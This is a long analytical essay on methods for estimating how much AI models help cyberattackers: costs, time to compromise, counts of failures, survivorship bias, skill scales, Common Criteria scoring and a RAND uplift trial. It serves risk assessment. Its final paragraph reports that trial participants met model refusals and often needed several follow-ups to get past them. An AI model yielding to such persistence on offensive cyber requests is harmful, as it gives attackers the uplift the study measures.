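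Littlewood and colleagues left open how to combine money, time and ability into one measure. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market price. He defined the cost to break a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability", and suggested that companies find it by offering rewards. If someone sells a company a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. If the company offers $5,000 for every new flaw, fixes each one and eventually stops receiving reports, it can claim that the cost is at least $5,000.

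Assessors can check expert estimates against rewards, at least for software flaws. But Schechter's measure and the DeepMind survey cover costs to different attackers. The cost to break is the least that any attacker would pay. It could fall because one specialist found a shortcut, even if the attack stayed just as expensive for everyone else. An assessor studying uplift for a particular criminal group needs to know what the step costs that group.

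That cost depends on what the group's time is worth. In the survey, a person-day costs about $2,000, assuming 250 working days a year. The table below compares this with a hypothetical attacker whose time is worth $100 a day.

| | Labour | Purchases | Cost at $2,000 a day | Cost at $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50 person-days | None | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Step 2 | 5 person-days | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,500 |

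Both attackers do the same work, but step 1 costs the most for the first attacker and step 2 costs the most for the second. If neither step required purchases, the salary would change the total cost but not each step's share of it. SaferAI's objection that cost estimates mix up time, money and knowledge therefore applies mainly to the final dollar figure. An assessor can avoid much of the problem by recording person-days and purchases separately, as the DeepMind experts did, and applying a salary only after choosing an attacker.

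### When the attacker has the money but not the means

*Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) began with the hypothesis that analysts could reduce an attacker's needs mostly to money, plus a few facts about the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues later followed the paper in splitting attacks into phases and asking for ranges.

For each phase of an attack, the analyst lists every resource the attacker needs, such as equipment, software, skills or an insider's help, and the ways to get each one. She gives each way a price range and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The attacker needs all the resources but only one way of getting each. In an example involving a ship's electronic chart system, the attacker could study the system by buying a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or by running a much cheaper software simulation. The range for the whole attack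 was wide, mostly because of this choice. A wide range in this model can therefore mean that the attacker has several options, even if the analyst is confident about the price of each.

Haga and colleagues first tried to identify likely attackers by comparing the total cost with each attacker's assumed wealth. They found this "not a very useful way" to do it, because the wealthiest attacker isn't always the most likely. They switched to ruling attackers out on five grounds: money, time, technical skill, willingness to break the law, and access to the target. In the ship example, the chart system was not connected to the internet, so the attacker had to get onto the bridge or bribe someone who worked there.

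An analyst can put a price on bribing a crew member, but she can't assume that the attacker will find one who accepts. The same problem arises with materials that suppliers sell only to licensed buyers, and with specialists who refuse to work for criminals. A very high price is a poor substitute for "unavailable" because it implies that a rich enough attacker could always pay.

Haga and colleagues had eight security professionals try an early version of the tool that didn't yet include the attacker profiles. All eight thought the diagrams would raise awareness of the threat, but seven had trouble distinguishing a resource from the different ways of getting it. The trial shows that practitioners can learn to build such a model, though it didn't test whether their prices were right.

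The DeepMind survey could miss AI that opens a step to less skilled people, as with step A in the earlier example, because every main estimate assumes the same capable attacker. If the step takes a median Google expert two days, the survey records about $4,000 of labour, whether or not an ordinary criminal could do it. Rodriguez and colleagues count knowledge as one of an attack's costs in their wider framework, but the survey leaves out most of that cost because it fixes the attacker's skill.

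### Cheap steps that usually fail

A cost estimate can also miss a bottleneck when each attempt is cheap but rarely works. If an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker should expect to spend $50,000 to succeed. An expert who thinks of a single attempt will answer $500. The assessor can prevent this by asking for the total cost of completing the step, including failed attempts.

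*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared the cost of running AI agents with what they could earn from rewards for finding software flaws. The comparison included the cost of each agent's runs on all 40 tasks, but only the rewards for the tasks that agent solved.

The DeepMind survey probably leaves out many failures. Its experts estimated the cost of attacks that had already happened, using descriptions of what the attackers did and achieved. Someone repeating a known attack doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that came before it, and the sample doesn't include groups that tried something similar and gave up.

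Including failures in the price also doesn't help if the attacker gets only one chance. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the operation, the attacker spends $500 and has a 99% chance of getting nothing. The $500 price doesn't show how unlikely the step is to succeed, so an assessor needs the probability of success as well.

An attacker may also be almost certain to complete a step and still have to spend a month on it. If AI reduces that month to a day, cost estimates reflect the benefit. Reconnaissance can't be the bottleneck in the models where Murray and colleagues set its success to 100%, but it was a bottleneck in seven of the thirteen attacks in the DeepMind survey.

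### Which attacks become worthwhile

Supporters of asking about cost can also reply that security professionals estimate it routinely. Those hired to attack a company's systems must estimate how many days the job will take before they agree a price. Afterwards, they can compare the estimate with the hours they worked. Few have comparable practice at estimating the chance that a criminal group succeeds. But they learn what a job costs their own team, working legally with a client's cooperation, and have to guess how much more it costs someone who must hide from the police.

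An assessor can also use cost to predict which attacks criminals will find worth attempting. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) includes a simple model in which a target has value V, an attack costs C, and its probability of success p depends on what both sides spend. An attacker who only wants profit should go ahead if

p × V > C

or, put another way, if the target is worth more than C/p. With a 10% chance of success and a cost of $15,000, an attack pays only if the target is worth more than $150,000. If AI cuts the cost to $6,000, targets worth more than $60,000 become profitable. The probability of success is still 10%, so an expert asked only about that would report no uplift, even though many smaller companies are now worth attacking.

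Asking for costs partly satisfies the National Academies committee, which wanted attackers' choices to be an output of the analysis. With costs, probabilities and the value of different targets, an assessor could calculate some of what SaferAI's experts have to estimate directly, such as how many groups attack.

The calculation depends on knowing what the attacker gains. The model assumes that a successful attacker gains everything the victim loses, an assumption Littlewood and colleagues had already rejected. A hospital may lose millions from an attack that earns the criminals a small ransom, and some attackers act out of revenge or curiosity. States and terrorists may not care about profit at all, but a limited budget can still rule out some of their options.

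The assessor must also decide how many victims to spread the cost over. Schechter noted that a system that costs $1,000 to break is safe enough to protect $100 only if the attacker can't spread the expense over ten or more thefts. At the survey's average of $206,700, weaponization would cost about $2,000 per victim if the attacker could reuse the same malware against 100 of them. The work needed for each new victim then matters more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI lowers this marginal cost by letting attackers delegate the work, especially when many targets become available at once, as when stolen passwords appear online in bulk. Experts will give very different answers for the first attack and the hundredth, so the assessor has to specify which one to price.

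Estimates can also easily overstate how far AI will reduce costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that public reports put the price of the most advanced phone and browser exploits in the millions of dollars. It cautions that this price need not fall to the cost of running an AI model, since many of the possible flaws in a model's output may have no value to an attacker. The relevant figure is the cost of a working attack, including the labour of checking and assembling the model's output.

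Even with an accurate price, we learn little about attackers who can easily pay it. A state intelligence agency or a successful ransomware gang can afford $206,700 for weaponization many times over. If AI cut the cost to $20,000, the savings would matter little to either, but having the malware ready months earlier might help them a great deal.

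## The case for asking how long a step takes or how many attempts fail

An attacker with plenty of money can still run out of time. An expert can estimate how many weeks a step takes to succeed, or how many attempts fail before one works. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the choice hardly matters because both estimates follow from that chance. But attackers also learn from failures, get caught or give up, which makes the choice matter a lot.

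### Converting between probability, attempts and time

As the three-step example showed, an attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Only the last one succeeds, so the expected number of failures is

1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p

If each attempt lasts d weeks and the next one starts at once, the expected time is

d/p

If each attempt at a step takes one week and works 20% of the time, the step takes an average of five attempts, including four failures, over five weeks. An expert who knows how long an attempt lasts can estimate the success rate, the number of failures or the total time, and the assessor can calculate the other two.

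The formula for time leaves out waiting. Suppose each one-week attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker must wait three weeks for new supplies after every failure. On average, the attacker needs ten attempts, which take 10 weeks, and the nine waits between them add 27, so the expected time is 37 weeks. An attacker who can run ten such attempts at once has a 65% chance of success in the first week and needs about a week and a half on average. If an AI system let the first attacker work like the second, the per-attempt probability would stay at 10%, and only an estimate of elapsed time would reflect the change.

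An assessor who combines a panel's answers also has to decide whether to average the chances of success or the expected numbers of attempts, because converting one average does not give the other. If one expert puts the chance of success at 5% and another at 20%, the average is 12.5%, which implies 8 attempts. But the first expert expects 20 attempts and the second expects 5, for an average of 12.5 attempts, which implies a chance of 8%.

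Even a correct average is a poor guide to when a particular attacker will finish. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, just over half of attackers have succeeded by the seventh attempt, 65% by the tenth, and 90% by the 22nd. An expert who says "ten weeks" might mean the average, the point by which half have succeeded, or the point by which nearly all have. Asking "By when would half of such attackers have got in?" is clearer because the answer is a definite point on the success curve.

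### Comparing the attacker's time with the defenders' response

The strongest reason to ask how long a step takes is that defenders need to know. Physical security is largely a matter of delaying intruders until guards arrive, since few walls can keep out a determined one forever.

Suppose a thief needs 10 minutes to cut through a fence and 12 minutes to open a vault, and guards arrive 15 minutes after an alarm. If the alarm sounds when he starts on the fence, he has 22 minutes of work left and the guards catch him. If the only alarm is on the vault and sounds when he starts on it, he leaves with three minutes to spare. Delay helps the guards only after the thief is detected, so the 10 minutes he spends on the fence count only in the first case.

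The same comparison works for a computer network. Suppose intruders set off an alert, then need five days to reach the company's backups, while the defenders need three days to lock them out. If AI cuts the five days to two, the intruders reach the backups before they are locked out. A probability of success would reflect this change only if experts were asked about success within three days, and the assessor would then need a new estimate for every company that responds faster or slower. One estimate of how the attacker's time varies can be used for all of them.

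Time is also easier to observe than a success rate. Investigators can often work out from a victim's logs when the intruders got in and when they reached what they wanted. To calculate a success rate, they would also need to count failed attempts, many of which go unnoticed. The main weakness of such records is that an intruder may take much longer than necessary. For example, spies who stay in a network for six months may have found what they came for in the first week.

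### Estimating the time to compromise a system

The best-known attempt to estimate how long attackers take comes from the Idaho National Laboratory. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2006), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues studied a small industrial control system. They define time to compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over one component.

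In their model, an attack takes one working day on average if the attacker already has a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for one of the component's known flaws. An attacker without an exploit tries the known flaws one after another, searching for an exploit or writing one. Each try takes 5.8 days on average, so the expected time is 5.8 days multiplied by the expected number of tries. If none of the known flaws is usable, the attacker must find a new one or wait until somebody else does.

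In the model, the number of exploits an attacker has ready rises with skill from 50 for a novice to 450 for an expert, and the share of known flaws the attacker can use rises from 15% to 100%. The component most exposed to attack had 19 known flaws. An expert has about a 60% chance of having an exploit ready for one of them. Using it takes a day. Otherwise the expert needs one attempt, which takes 5.8 days, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. The table gives the model's estimates in days for that component before and after a security upgrade, and for an imaginary version with no known flaws.

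| Attacker | Before the upgrade (19 known flaws) | After the upgrade (11 known flaws) | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The upgrade removed 86% of the flaws in the whole system but only 8 of the 19 in this component, and it delayed an expert by less than a day. That delay would not have helped defenders who needed a week to respond.

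In the last column, about 15 of the expert's 21 days are the average delay until a new flaw turns up. If the attacker spends those days waiting, an estimate in person-days would leave them out. McQueen and colleagues describe time to compromise as a measure of effort, assuming that the attacker works at a steady rate, but that assumption doesn't fit an attacker who waits for other people's discoveries.

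The figures are rough, and McQueen and colleagues warn that they had not validated them. They chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily". One security writer had said that preparing a serious attack takes a few days, while pairs of amateurs in an experiment needed about four hours. The 5.8-day figure, from a 2004 industry report, is the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code. That time depends on whoever writes the code first, so the figure may be much too low for an attacker who has to write the code alone.

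Such a model is safer for comparing two designs than for predicting a date, because some of its errors will affect both designs equally. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* proposes the average time to compromise for such comparisons.

An assessor also has to state when the clock starts. *The beta-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) describes time to compromise as the expected time that a system stays uncompromised, given the threats around it. That can include years in which nobody attacks. An expert who answers "three years" and a colleague who answers "three days" could both be right if the first starts the clock when the system goes online and the second starts it when an attacker begins work.

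### Human time as a scale of difficulty

Researchers who test AI models also use time to measure how hard a task is, even when they aren't interested in how long an attack would last. Cybench, for example, ranks puzzles by the fastest human solve time, and this ranking works fairly well for AI too. Murray and colleagues note that a model rarely solves puzzles that took people a long time if it can't solve the quicker ones.

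The hours on this scale come from the fastest of many teams, however, so they depend on how many teams tried. Suppose a team needs 50 hours on average to solve a puzzle, with a constant chance of success in every hour. The fastest of five teams will then take 10 hours on average, and the fastest of 100 will take half an hour, even though the puzzle is equally hard in both contests.

The scale also has few points at the difficult end. Only one of the 40 puzzles took the fastest team as long as a day, but some attack steps take skilled people weeks. An expert judging such a step from puzzle results must extrapolate far beyond the hardest puzzle.

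An AI model's position on the scale depends on the test conditions. Murray and colleagues describe two evaluations from 2024 that tested several of the same models. In the first, no model working without guidance solved a puzzle that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. In the second, the testers used their own supporting software, and every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles that had taken people up to 32 minutes. Newer models far exceed both results, but an expert told only that a model "can do 30-minute tasks" still needs to know what tools it had.

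She also needs to know how often it succeeded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes half the time. A stricter version requires it to succeed 80% of the time. The two can differ widely. Take an invented model whose chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

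4/(4 + t)

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model completes the task |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 36 hours | 10% |

This model has a four-hour horizon at 50% and a one-hour horizon at 80%. Which figure is relevant depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. If a failure would expose the whole operation, the attacker needs a model that works nearly every time, and may be able to trust this one only with tasks of a few minutes. If the attacker can check the results and run the model again, even the 10% success rate in the bottom row is useful, because ten independent runs have a 65% chance of at least one success.

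The hours in a time horizon measure a skilled person's work, so they also don't estimate how long an attack takes. The AI may finish the same task in minutes or take longer than the person would.

### Counting failures in trial-and-error work

An attacker repeats some steps until they work, such as guessing a password, sending deceptive emails or carrying out a laboratory procedure. For these steps, it can be more useful to ask how many attempts fail than how long the step takes. Each failure uses up materials and may alert someone, so an attacker may run out of attempts long before running out of time.

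Counting failures also separates two kinds of help that a time estimate combines. Suppose an attacker has materials for five attempts, each taking two weeks with a 10% chance of success. The expected time, ignoring the limit on materials, is 20 weeks. AI could cut that to 10 weeks by either halving the length of an attempt or doubling the chance of success.

| | Expected time without a limit on materials | Expected failures without that limit | Chance of success within five attempts |
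|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 weeks | 9 | 41% |
| AI halves the length of an attempt | 10 weeks | 9 | 41% |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 10 weeks | 4 | 67% |

An expert who estimated only how long the step takes would report the same uplift for both kinds of AI. But for this attacker, doubling the chance of success matters far more, because faster attempts only use up the materials sooner.

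The main difficulty is again that experts may disagree about what counts as one attempt. In the earlier example this changed the answer from 20% to 49%, but it can change a count of failures far more. Suppose a criminal sends emails that each have a 0.1% chance of fooling the recipient. If each email is an attempt, the criminal should expect 999 failures before the first success. If a batch of 1,000 emails is an attempt, each batch has a 63% chance of success, and the criminal should expect about 0.6 failures, less than a thousandth as many. Asking how long it takes to fool the first recipient avoids this problem because the assessor doesn't have to divide the work into attempts.

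Murray and colleagues estimate attempts per year, which is a different count because each attempt is a whole attack and can include hundreds of tries at one step.

### When a failure changes the next attempt

The conversion formulas assume that the tenth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If every attacker has a 10% chance on every attempt, 65% of them succeed within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But as with step B in the three-step example, the 10% could mean that one attacker in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Then only 10% succeed, no matter how many attempts they make.

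Attackers may also learn by ruling things out. In McQueen and colleagues' model, an attacker who fails with one flaw never tries it again. If exactly one of ten flaws is usable, the chance of picking it first is 10%, but every attacker finds it by the tenth try, after an average of 5.5 tries.

| What lies behind the 10% | Succeed within 1 try | Within 5 tries | Within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
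| Every attacker rules out one of ten options each time | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Every attacker has a 10% chance each time | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| One attacker in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Asking for the expected number of failures doesn't solve the problem. If nine attackers in ten can never succeed and the rest succeed on their first try, the average number of failures is infinite. But an expert is likely to answer from the attackers she has seen succeed and report that the step takes one try.

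It is more useful to follow up by asking how likely a second attempt is to succeed if the first fails. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. The second then has about an 11% chance if the attacker has ruled out one of ten options, 10% if every try has the same chance, and zero if anyone who fails once will always fail. The answer also helps the assessor judge what AI would change. An AI system that let attackers try ten times as often would make a large difference if every try had a 10% chance, but none if 90% of attackers lacked something they couldn't gain by trying again.

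Detection makes the conversion unreliable too. Let q be the chance that a failure leads the defenders to discover the attacker and end the operation. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails undetected, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and is then back at the start. The chance S of eventually succeeding is therefore S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives

S = p/(p + q − pq)

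With a 10% chance of success on each attempt and a 20% chance of detection after each failure, 36% of attackers eventually succeed. Without detection, all of them would succeed if they kept trying.

The step also looks easier than it is when only successful attackers are counted. Each attempt has a 28% chance of ending the operation in success or capture, so operations last 3.6 attempts on average, whichever way they end. Successful attackers therefore average between two and three failures before getting through. Without the defenders, the average would be nine failures. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 50%, fewer attackers would succeed, and those who did would average fewer than two attempts. An analyst who studied only successful attacks might conclude that the step had become easier.

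### Why success stories hide the bottleneck

Time has the same problem whenever attackers face a deadline, and the best explanation of it comes from work on the origins of life. Some biologists think the evolution of intelligent life required several extremely improbable steps. The economist Robin Hanson asked how this could fit the fossil record, in which each major step seems to have taken at most a couple of billion years. If a step should take trillions of years on average, it seems odd that it happened so quickly.

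*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) shows that this isn't odd, using the example of someone who has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, and each extra dial makes a lock take ten times as long to open. Almost no one opens all five in time. The table compares how long each lock normally takes with how long it took the few people who succeeded.

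| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time for those who opened all five within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

Those who succeeded had an average of 14 minutes left. Among them, the lock that normally takes 100 hours took no longer than the one that takes 10.

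The explanation needs only a little mathematics. Suppose there are n steps in a fixed order and a deadline T. While the attacker is working on step i, the chance of completing it is constant over time, and with no deadline it would take aᵢ on average. The probability density for completing the step after exactly tᵢ is

(1/aᵢ) × e^(−tᵢ/aᵢ)

If aᵢ is much longer than T, the exponential factor stays close to 1 for any time before the deadline. The density is then about 1/aᵢ, whether the step takes a day or almost the whole period. Multiplying the densities for all n steps gives

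(1/a₁) × (1/a₂) × … × (1/aₙ)

This product doesn't depend on how long any of the steps took. Among attackers who finish before the deadline, every way of dividing T between the n steps and the time left over is therefore equally likely. That makes n + 1 pieces, none of which tends to be longer than the others. They add up to T, so each averages

T/(n + 1)

The difficulty of a step affects how many attackers finish but has almost no effect on how long the step took those who did.

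In an invented pathway with two hard steps, many groups each have 12 months to finish. With no deadline, the first step would take a group 10 years on average and the second 100 years. About one group in 2,000 completes both in time. Those groups spend about four months on each step and have about four months left. An expert who studied only the successful groups would conclude that the steps were equally hard, although the second is ten times harder.

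Asking only about successful attempts can also miss uplift. Suppose AI makes the second step ten times easier, so that it would take 10 years with no deadline. About ten times as many groups now succeed, but the successful ones still spend about four months on that step. An expert asked "If they succeed, how long does it take them?" would give the same answer with and without AI, so the assessor would record no uplift.

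However, giving attackers more time has a large effect on their chance of success. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t as proportional to tⁿ, which implies that doubling the time in this example would make success about four times as likely.

The equal-time result applies only to steps that most attackers would fail to complete before the deadline, and it assumes that attackers don't learn as they go. An easy step takes about its usual time even in successful attacks, so incident records are a reasonable guide to how long criminals need for steps they complete routinely. The equality also holds only on average. Hanson notes that the time for a hard step varies greatly between successes, with a standard deviation of at least 76% of the average. If one step took much longer than another in a single successful attack,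 that is weak evidence about which was harder.

Some bottlenecks take no time. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) extends the model to "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be retried. Persuading an insider to help could be one, if an insider who refuses would call the police. Even if 99% of attackers fail at such a step, it adds no time to the attacks that succeed. The paper also allows for fixed delays, such as a delivery that always takes two months. A delay like that leaves less time for the other steps and may be the longest part of every successful attack, but it may stop far fewer attackers than a hard step that appears much shorter.

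An assessor can avoid the error by including the attackers who failed. Suppose 100 groups each work on a single step for up to a year, and ten succeed after an average of six months. The ten spent a total of 60 months on the step and the other 90 spent 1,080, which is 114 months of work per success. If the chance of success is constant over time, the step takes about 114 months on average, rather than the six months an expert would estimate after hearing only about the successful groups.

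## The case for asking what skill a step requires

Estimates of probability, cost and time all assume a specified attacker. A government deciding whether to restrict an AI model often doesn't have one in mind, because it wants to know who could complete the step at all. Asking experts for the minimum skill the step requires answers that question directly.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could help attackers. "Capability uplift" enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, while "throughput uplift" increases the speed and scale of attacks. Suppose 500 people have the specialist training that a step needs, another 200,000 have general training in the field, and one person in 10,000 in either group would want to carry out the attack. The expected number of willing attackers is then 0.05 among the specialists and 20 among those with general training. AI that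 makes specialists twice as fast would probably help no attackers, because probably none of the specialists is willing. AI that lets people with general training do the step would raise the expected number of capable attackers about 400-fold.

This argument is strongest for rare and catastrophic attacks, which few people know how to carry out. Many criminal groups can already run a ransomware attack, so how often and how cheaply they do it may matter more than whether another thousand people could run one.

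### Naming a person or a level

The simplest approach is to ask the expert to name the least skilled person who could succeed, but the answer depends on what "could" means. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a step within a month, a technical student 15%, a working professional 60% and a specialist 90%. The answer is the professional if "could" means at least a 50% chance, but the novice if it means at least a 1% chance.

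The choice can matter a lot when the groups differ in size. If 1,000 novices and ten specialists attempt this step, about 20 novices and nine specialists succeed. An assessor who required an even chance of success would have ruled out the novices, who account for most of the successes.

Experts can instead place the step on a scale of skill levels. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses four levels for cyber tasks: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* links the apprentice level to less than a year of experience and the expert level to more than ten. According to the report, AI models first succeeded at expert-level tasks in 2025, two years after they had reached apprentice level.

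Experts can give a difficulty level quickly, but it may reflect more than skill. In *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016), 39 security experts rated how hard various components were to attack, both overall and on separate characteristics. "Inherent difficulty" had the most weight in the overall rating, possibly because the experts saw little difference between the two. In *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk* (2019), experts gave ranges. They were less certain about a step's overall difficulty when they were less certain about its inherent difficulty, whether tools were available, or how easily an attacker could go unnoticed. Publishing a tool can therefore lower a step's difficulty rating without changing how much an attacker would have to know to do the step unaided.

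### Scoring an attack with Common Criteria

A third approach is to score several factors separately and add the points. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calculates an attack's "attack potential" this way. The factors and points below come from its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
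|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

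A total of 0–9 is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product fails its evaluation if an attack succeeds against it with a total below the minimum for the chosen assurance level.

The methodology's example is a terminal protected by a pass number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers, and the system forbids 14 of those because they are simple sequences. An attacker has to try half of the remaining 5,026 on average. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses in each period, or 60 an hour, without locking it. At that rate the attack takes about 42 hours.

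A layman can do this within a week, with standard equipment and public knowledge. The published total is 1, for elapsed time. The methodology also describes the access as "easy", which should add another point. But under its own definitions, 42 hours at a terminal is too long for "easy" and counts as "moderate", which would bring the total to 5. The product fails either way, because any successful attack that scores below 10 fails it at every level. But the discrepancy shows that people can disagree about how to apply the definitions even in a simple case.

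The total also doesn't answer the question of who could carry out the attack. The two attacks below are invented.

| Factor | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five months: 15 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
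| Total | 15 (Moderate) | 15 (Moderate) |

Any patient person can carry out attack 1, but attack 2 needs an expert. If an AI system let a layman do the expert's part of attack 2, that attack's total would fall to 9. If the system instead cut attack 1 from five months to two weeks, attack 1's total would fall to 2. An assessor who looked only at totals would conclude that speeding up attack 1 mattered more, although it wouldn't enable anyone new to attack. To find the minimum skill an attack requires, she has to read the expertise row separately.

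The points imply exchange rates between factors. For example, going from layman to expert adds 6 points, as does going from one week to two months. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies, and the smartcard version does adjust them. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, the general scheme gives at most 19 points for time and 8 for expertise. The smartcard scheme scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately, and the maximums for the two stages add up to 16 points for time and 13 for expertise.

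### Turning skill into a probability

When an expert gives a step a 20% chance of success, the figure combines the attacker's ability and the step's difficulty. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, ask how an assessor should update such a figure if the expert had an amateur in mind, but the attacker is now a national security agency and the defenders have since fixed some flaws. They propose estimating ability and difficulty separately, so that the assessor can change the attacker without asking experts about every step again.

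One way to combine them is the minimum-skill rule: the attacker succeeds if her skill is at least equal to the step's difficulty, and otherwise fails. Another comes from item response theory, a method for analysing test results. If β is the attacker's skill and δ is the step's difficulty on the same scale, the probability of success is

P = e^(β−δ) / (1 + e^(β−δ))

An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. In an example by Pieters and colleagues, an attacker with a skill of 1 can either complete two steps, with difficulties of 1 and 0.5, or crack a password, with a difficulty of 1.5. For the password, β − δ is −0.5, so

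P = 0.607 / 1.607 = 38%

The other two steps have chances of 50% and 62%, so the chance of completing both is 31%. Cracking the password is therefore the attacker's best option. Under the minimum-skill rule, cracking it would count as impossible, so a defender who relied on that rule would protect the wrong route.

The formula also makes uplift easy to calculate in principle. If AI raises the attacker's skill from 1 to 2, the chance of cracking the password rises to 62% and the chance of completing the other route rises to 60%. The assessor changes one number instead of three, but this assumes that AI helps equally with every step.

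The minimum-skill rule works better the more skill matters for the step. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), which studies question answering, uses a common extension of the formula that multiplies β − δ by a "discriminability" factor. With a factor of 1, an attacker half a point below the step's difficulty has a 38% chance of success, and one half a point above it has a 62% chance. With a factor of 10, the chances are 0.7% and 99.3%, so the minimum-skill rule is almost exactly right. The rule therefore suits a step that people either know how to do or don't, but not one that depends heavily on luck, such as getting a stranger to open an email.

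FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a model companies use to estimate cyber risk in financial terms, makes a similar comparison using percentiles. In the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), "threat capability" is an attacker's rank among all attackers, and "resistance strength" is the rank that the defences can withstand. Suppose a group is equally likely to fall anywhere from the 50th to the 75th percentile, and the defences stop everyone below the 70th. The group's chance of getting through is 5/25, or 20%. If AI moves the group's whole range up ten percentiles, the chance rises to 15/25, or 60%.

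Percentiles are awkward for measuring AI uplift, however, because they are relative. If AI makes every attacker more capable, their ranking may not change. The analyst then has to record the attackers' improvement as a fall in resistance strength, even though the defences are the same.

An expert can't easily say that a step has a difficulty of 1.5, because the scale has no natural unit. It is better to estimate skill and difficulty from results. Pieters, van der Ven and Probst, in *A Move in the Security Measurement Stalemate*, suggest adapting the Elo ratings used in chess, treating each attack as a game between an attacker and a defence. *Quantitative Penetration Testing with Item Response Theory* (2013) proposes using records from security testers, who can easily note how long each step takes, and adjusting for each tester's skill. Simulations support that proposal, but real attackers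 don't report their failures.

### The RAND trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

Researchers can also measure skill directly by having people with different levels of training attempt the same steps. AISI commissioned such a study from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results of this randomised controlled trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half of them had access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack.

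On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. But the estimates of uplift in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each would have had about 40 people with AI and 40 without, so 18 points would be about seven people. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

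Even if the 18 and 5 points were exact, they wouldn't show that AI had added more to the novices' skill. Suppose AI adds 0.8 to everyone's skill in the logistic formula. A 40% chance of success rises to 60%, a 90% chance to 95%, and a 1% chance to about 2%. The first gain is 20 points and the second is 5, although AI added the same amount of skill. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss the third gain, so the near-universal failures on the harder chains are weak evidence that AI didn't help there.

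The speed comparison includes only people who finished, so it could understate the benefit of AI. If AI enabled weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would lower the average speed of the group with AI.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to continue rather than improving their performance equally throughout. Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-ups.

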